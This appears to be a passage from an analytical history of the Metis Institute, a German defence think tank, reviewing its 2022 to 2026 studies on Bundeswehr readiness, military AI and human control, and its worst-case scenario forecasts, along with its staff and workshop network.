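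Tsetsos began the Metis Institute's resilience study by arguing that states had mainly faced threats in the past, meaning opponents with both the ability and the intention to harm them. Now, he wrote, they mostly faced risks, where the opponent or the intention is unclear, and hazards such as pandemics. He saw most states moving away from defence and towards resilience as a result. Many people would have agreed in November 2020, during a pandemic and fifteen months before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

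## Studies, staff and partners since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 brought back the kind of threat that Tsetsos had thought most states were leaving behind. The defence of Germany and its allies, until then one theme among many at Metis, became the main one. The institute continued to publish on other subjects, including a study on UN peacekeeping in May 2022 and one on stability in Africa a year later.

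### From the Zeitenwende to "Fight Tonight"

Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced the Zeitenwende on 27 February 2022, along with a special fund of 100 billion euros for the Bundeswehr. In the Metis Institute's study No. 31, of November 2022, Sauer argued that the change went far beyond money and required Germany to rethink its defence, its approach to arms control and its mentality.

Sauer argued that Europe now had to organise its security against Russia rather than with it. Because the EU countries could not protect themselves without the United States, he wanted Germany to "Trump-proof" its defence by strengthening the European part of NATO. Trump was out of office at the time and would win again two years later, but Sauer did not predict his return.

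He expected an "ice age" in arms control, because rebuilding trust in Russia would take years or decades. He still wanted Germany to look for ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war, even during the fighting and with Putin in power, since Putin's successor might be no easier to deal with.

Sauer was hardest on the ministry. He wrote that it was more hierarchical than other ministries, and that officials diluted ideas as they passed them upwards until nothing was left. He proposed clearer responsibilities, a culture in which an error does not end a career, and the return of the ministry's policy planning staff. Pistorius set up a planning and command staff in 2023. There is no evidence that he got the idea from Metis, and as a new minister he had his own reasons to want such a staff.

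By March 2026 the worry was that the reforms would come too late. In "Fight Tonight" (No. 47), Masala accepts that the Bundeswehr could be ready to deter Russia by about 2029, but argues that the attacker chooses the time and place and might not wait. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the head of the German army, had been telling his troops to prepare for an earlier attack since he took office, so Masala was developing an idea that the armed forces already had.

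Masala would first survey soldiers in units that must be able to move within 24 hours, to find out how many consider themselves ready to go at once and why the others do not. If the reason is childcare or a sick relative, the Bundeswehr can help. If soldiers are not mentally prepared to fight, he thinks it should change its recruitment and training, using American programmes for coping with extreme stress as a model. He also wants the whole army, not only special forces, to practise with small drones and anti-drone ammunition, and he would put realistic training ahead of occupational safety.

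He suggests making better use of captured Russian weapons. Germany has many of them, and examining them systematically could show how to defeat them. He also recommends that the Bundeswehr buy what is already on the market, in this order: ammunition and spare parts, electronic warfare, short-range air defence, command and reconnaissance systems, long-range precision weapons, and logistics. New anti-aircraft tanks will not arrive in useful numbers until the early 2030s, so he proposes stopgaps such as interceptor drones and light vehicles with machine guns.

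The ranking is the most useful part of the study because an official can use it to decide what to buy first, but Masala gives no prices or delivery times. It is also odd that he ranks logistics last, since he writes that the Bundeswehr has limited ability to move its units quickly and keep them supplied, and long-range missiles would not help a brigade that had run out of fuel.

### AI in the armed forces

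Sauer's first study had been about weapons that choose their own targets. In April 2024 he and Julian Werner looked at what else AI could do for an army, in the Metis Institute's Study No. 40. They used the OODA loop, a model of decision-making from the American air force officer John Boyd, in which a fighter observes, orients, decides, acts and then starts again. Whoever gets through the loop faster can act before the opponent has caught up. The authors imagined an infantry operation by the Bundeswehr's Rapid Response Forces Division:

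- **Observe.** AI combines pictures from drones with data from radios, helmet cameras, phones and satellites.
- **Orient.** It turns the pictures into 3D models of streets and buildings, and soldiers ask it aloud for a covered approach or a landing zone. It also sorts what the scouts have found and ranks possible targets.
- **Decide.** A human commander decides. AI simulates the options and compares them, which can expose a plan that rests on the commander's habits or biases.
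- **Act.** AI drafts the order and helps the units below to break it down into their own tasks. Soldiers can ask for terrain data or a weather forecast without going through headquarters.

The last step does not have to involve a weapon. The paper's example is "Grille", a drone then in testing, which can carry up to 700 kilograms and is meant to fly wounded soldiers out of combat.

Sauer and Werner used two figures from Greek myth to describe how people and machines might work together. A centaur has a human head on a horse's body. In a centaur team, the machine supplies the senses and the strength, and a person who knows the situation checks each target and takes responsibility for the attack. A Minotaur has a bull's head on a human body. In a Minotaur team, a system produces targets so quickly that an officer approves one every minute, or every second, without understanding why the system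 chose it. The officer is still formally responsible but has fallen into automation bias, the tendency to trust whatever a machine proposes.

The authors wanted the Bundeswehr to keep "meaningful human control". This requires operators to understand the system well enough to predict its effects and to be able to step in at any time, but not to steer every machine by remote control. Operators can take legal and ethical responsibility for the result only if they have this control.

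The same software could produce either a centaur or a Minotaur, depending on how much time the officer has. The study does not specify how much time is enough, and an army that wants to decide faster will be tempted to cut it. Sauer and Werner thought that no single design for human control would suit every operation, so they recommended that the Bundeswehr test systems in exercises and train its people for each use. Exercises would also show which systems soldiers are willing to use. In repeated American surveys, members of the armed forces were more sceptical of autonomous weapons than the general public. The advice is sensible, although exercises can only partly reproduce the pressure that makes an exhausted officer stop checking the software's output.

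They also wrote that the Bundeswehr "urgently" needed a policy on AI and autonomy. Sauer had recommended a policy on autonomous weapons six years earlier, in Study No. 1, but the ministry had been slow to act on the advice.

Part of the argument is already dated. The authors called ChatGPT relatively immature and wrote that machines could not yet imagine possible futures or justify a decision. AI systems can now work on open-ended problems for hours, compare plans and give reasons for choosing one. That weakens the technical case for leaving decisions to people, but not the legal and moral case that a machine cannot be held responsible for a death.

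No later Metis Study appears to be devoted to AI, but the institute's researchers have continued to work on it. Its workshop programmes include a February 2025 talk on AI, drones and the future of warfare, and another a year later on humanoid robots in conflict.

### "Worst Cases" and what happened next

In *Worst Cases*, published by the Metis Institute in May 2024 as No. 41, Tsetsos described five futures that would be especially bad for Europe. He gave no probabilities or calendar dates, writing only that such extreme developments are often less likely than others but would have profound effects.

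Tsetsos drew on power transition theory, which explains major wars by shifts in power between states. Under this theory, a preventive war becomes more likely once a challenger has about 80 per cent of the leading state's power, and a global war is almost unavoidable once the challenger overtakes the leader. The theory is relevant to China and the United States but doesn't help in judging whether Trump would win an election or Israel would invade Lebanon, so much of the detail must have come from his own reading of current politics.

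His scenario of a war with Iran came closest to actual events. In the scenario, Israel attacks Hezbollah in southern Lebanon, Iran fires missiles at Israel, Israel bombs Iran's nuclear programme, and the war draws in the United States. Israel invaded southern Lebanon on 1 October 2024, and Iran launched nearly 200 missiles at Israel the same day. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and the United States joined in. A larger American-Israeli war against Iran began on 28 February 2026.

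Some of the details were wrong. Tsetsos expected Iranian attacks on American troops to bring the United States into the war, but in June 2025 the Americans struck first. He also expected Iran's allied militias to grow stronger. Instead, Israel killed most of Hezbollah's leaders in 2024, and that December Iran's ally Bashar al-Assad lost power in Syria.

The scenario of a weaker NATO under Trump has partly come true. In 2025 Trump improved relations with Russia, withdrew from international organisations, preferred bilateral deals and imposed tariffs, as Tsetsos had described. But the withdrawal of 5,000 soldiers from Germany is much smaller than the drastic worldwide cut in American troops in the scenario. NATO still exists, and in 2025 its members agreed to spend far more on defence.

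Analysts are nevertheless pessimistic about the alliance. SWP, a Berlin institute that advises the German government and parliament, warns Europeans in *US Defence Policy* (2026) against the "false hope" that NATO will survive Trump's second term in its current form. Public opinion has also shifted. *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (Kommer, Bohrn and Schmidt, 2026) reports that nearly three in four EU citizens want the EU to go its own way after decades of close cooperation with the United States.

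Part of Tsetsos's 2024 scenario for the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, had already happened when he published it. He wrote that Russia had strengthened its position there after several coups and the expulsion of Western troops. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the regional bloc ECOWAS in January 2025, as he had described, but they had announced this before he published. Russia's success has since looked shakier. In autumn 2025 jihadists cut off much of the fuel supply to Mali's capital, even though Russian forces were in the country. The scenario also had millions of migrants gathering at Europe's borders, but this did not happen, and irregular arrivals in the EU fell in both 2024 and 2025.

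The other two scenarios have not come true. In the Ukrainian one, Russia takes everything east of the Dnieper, and what is left of Ukraine becomes a demilitarised buffer zone outside the EU and NATO. At the end of 2025 Russia held about a fifth of the country but not Kramatorsk, Sloviansk or Zaporizhzhia, which all fall in the scenario. The war was still going on in mid-2026. Tsetsos was right that American support would drop after a Republican election victory, but European governments replaced much of it. In the Taiwan scenario, China blockades the island, lands troops and occupies a third of it before the United States, taking heavy losses, drives them out. China has rehearsed a blockade but has not imposed one.

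### What a correct scenario proves

In *Worst Cases II*, which the Metis Institute published in June 2026 as No. 49, Tsetsos writes that "some" of the 2024 scenarios became part of Europe's reality in less than twelve months, but he does not name them. Trump's return and the Sahel fit that period best. Israel and Iran also exchanged fire during that time, but the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites came in the thirteenth month.

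He also claims that worst-case scenarios in general are coming true more often, but he offers only his own five as evidence. To support the claim, he would need to compare many scenarios over many years.

The scenarios in "Worst Cases" cannot be scored for accuracy the way stated probabilities can. A common method for scoring probabilities, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 70 per cent to something that then happened scores 0.09, and one who gave it 20 per cent scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, and the average over many forecasts shows who has skill. If a scenario in "Worst Cases" comes true, it looks like a success, and if it does not, the author can say that it was only a warning.

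Many others saw the same dangers as Tsetsos, and a careful newspaper reader could have drawn up much the same list. Simon and Boswinkel (2024), in *Ukraine Futures*, included a Russian victory among four possible outcomes of the war. Their less likely "wild cards" included a crisis over Taiwan, an American withdrawal from NATO, and a war between Iran and Israel. In June 2024 the Körber-Stiftung, a German foundation, ran a policy game about a decisive Russian victory. Trump was also a strong candidate. *Imagining Trump 2.0* (2024), from the European think tank ECFR, noted that in May 2024 he was ahead in national polls and in five of the six key swing states.

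Tsetsos deliberately does not assign probabilities to his scenarios. In a footnote to the second study, he explains that strategic foresight leaves open how likely the scenarios are and in what order they might happen. By contrast, analysts at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gave a probability for each risk in *Top Ten Global Risks for 2024*, while warning that they could be wrong. Leaving out probabilities is reasonable for someone who wants to prepare officials rather than predict events, but then he should not treat the events as proof that the method works.

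It is fairer to judge the study by whether it helped anyone prepare, and there it was weak. It described each scenario's consequences at length but ended without recommendations. An official who read the fifth scenario would have learned that Europe might have to defend itself without the United States, but not what to buy or whom to talk to first.

### The new scenarios

"Worst Cases II" has five new scenarios:

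- Israel and Turkey go to war over influence in Syria. NATO splits over whether to support Turkey, and Russia and China move closer to it.
- Jihadists build a "caliphate belt" of territory and smuggling routes from the Atlantic to the Euphrates.
- A right-wing populist coalition wins an early election in Germany. It stops military aid to Ukraine, blocks new sanctions on Russia and weakens the constitutional courts.
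- Swarms of drones and cyberattacks close the Strait of Malacca, the main shipping route between the Indian Ocean and East Asia. Nobody can prove who is responsible.
- The United States makes its promise to defend its allies depend on economic and other concessions. Within eighteen months NATO survives only on paper.

Tsetsos again gives no probabilities, but does give a few dates and durations, mostly for how fast a crisis would unfold. The Malacca scenario assumes that by 2030 the necessary weapons will have spread even to militant groups. The strait then becomes unusable within four to six weeks, and ships return after about four months.

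Unlike in 2024, Tsetsos connects the scenarios. For example, the loss of the Malacca route makes Germany more dependent on Russian and Chinese trade corridors, which adds to the pressure to lift sanctions and helps the populists. Once in power, they seek better relations with Moscow, which helps break up NATO. Tsetsos presents these links only as possibilities.

Tsetsos also changes theories without explaining why. In long cycle theory, international orders rise and fall over roughly 100 to 130 years. He places the world at the start of a phase in which rival blocs form against the leading power. He would count an Israeli-Turkish war as a sign of this phase only if Turkey irreversibly joined the bloc around China and Russia. If the West could win Turkey back, he would call the war a regional crisis. This is a weak test, because it could take decades to know whether a change of sides was irreversible.

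The second study recommends that Germany stop assuming the United States will lead in a crisis. It says Germany should invest in air defence, long-range weapons, ammunition and protection against drones, stockpile important materials, and bring companies into crisis planning in advance. The Bundeswehr should also prepare to help at home while defending allies abroad. Most of these measures would be useful in several of the scenarios, which is a good reason to adopt them. Tsetsos is less helpful on priorities. He wants a new strategy for the Mediterranean and North Africa without taking anything from the eastern flank, although he writes elsewhere in the study that Europe's navies lack the resources to meet all the demands on them.

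The German scenario is bold for an institute at a federal university. It names no party, but the kind of government it describes would run the ministry that Metis advises.

### Rosert, the research team and the network

Elvira Rosert became head of strategy in May 2026, according to the Metis Institute's *Curriculum Vitae* for her. She had been a junior professor at the University of Hamburg and its institute for peace research for the previous nine years, with visiting posts in Berlin and Dresden. She received her doctorate from Frankfurt in 2016 for work on humanitarian arms control, and had already worked with Sauer on autonomous weapons. According to the institute's *Dr. Elvira Rosert*, she has also advised the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence on arms control, and the Chancellery on the pandemic. She was born in Vilnius and speaks Russian. She also studies when prevention and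 foresight succeed.

In September 2025 the Metis Institute listed Carlotta Dieckmann, Benjamin Gätcke, Maximilian Gentes and Luisa Hanke on its research team. Werner, who had co-written the AI study the year before, was not listed. It is unclear who has joined or left since.

The institute has published studies at an uneven pace. After "Worst Cases", it took seventeen months to publish the next three, ending in October 2025 with No. 44, on Islamist terrorism. It then reached No. 49 within eight months. The subjects in between included deterrence and the future of alliances between democracies (*Zukunft globaler demokratischer Allianzen*, 2025).

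During the slow period Metis started a series of foresight workshops abroad. It held the first in Athens in February 2025, jointly with the German and British defence ministries and the University of Plymouth. The programme included speakers from Greece, India and Saudi Arabia, and an exercise on war in space with groups working on Taiwan, the far north and the Red Sea. Staff of the arms company BAE Systems were to lead the exercise's briefing. They know the subject, but BAE also sells military space technology, so participants had reason to be careful with its account of the threat.

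The second workshop was in Brazil that December. The Metis Institute's *Great power strategies, regional dynamics and maritime security thematic symposium* (2025) lists the German Aerospace Center and the Brazilian Naval War College as partners. The third was back in Athens in February 2026. The Metis Institute added the Hellenic National Defence College as a partner and brought in a speaker from South Korea's defence university. One Metis talk there, on "three worst-cases of Western decline", was probably an early version of the June study.

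The Metis Institute does not publish a list of the network's members, so these programmes are the best guide to who belongs to it. Tsetsos teaches at both Plymouth and the Greek college, which suggests the network grew at least partly out of his contacts.

Metis also holds events at the Munich Security Conference. Its home page mentions a conversation there with "the new German Defence Minister" but gives no name or date. The minister could have been Kramp-Karrenbauer in 2020, Christine Lambrecht in 2022 or Pistorius in 2023, each of whom had taken office within the previous year. The page lists the event between a workshop from July 2022 and a meeting from 2018, so Pistorius is the least likely of the three if the newest events come first.

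Masala has reached a far larger audience with a scenario of his own, the book *If Russia Wins*, in which Russia attacks a NATO country to find out whether the alliance will respond. The American edition came out in January 2026. The introduction to an extract, *What Happens if Russia Wins the War it Started in Ukraine?* (2026), mentions editions in nineteen territories. Masala wrote the book as a warning to the West, under his own name rather than the institute's.
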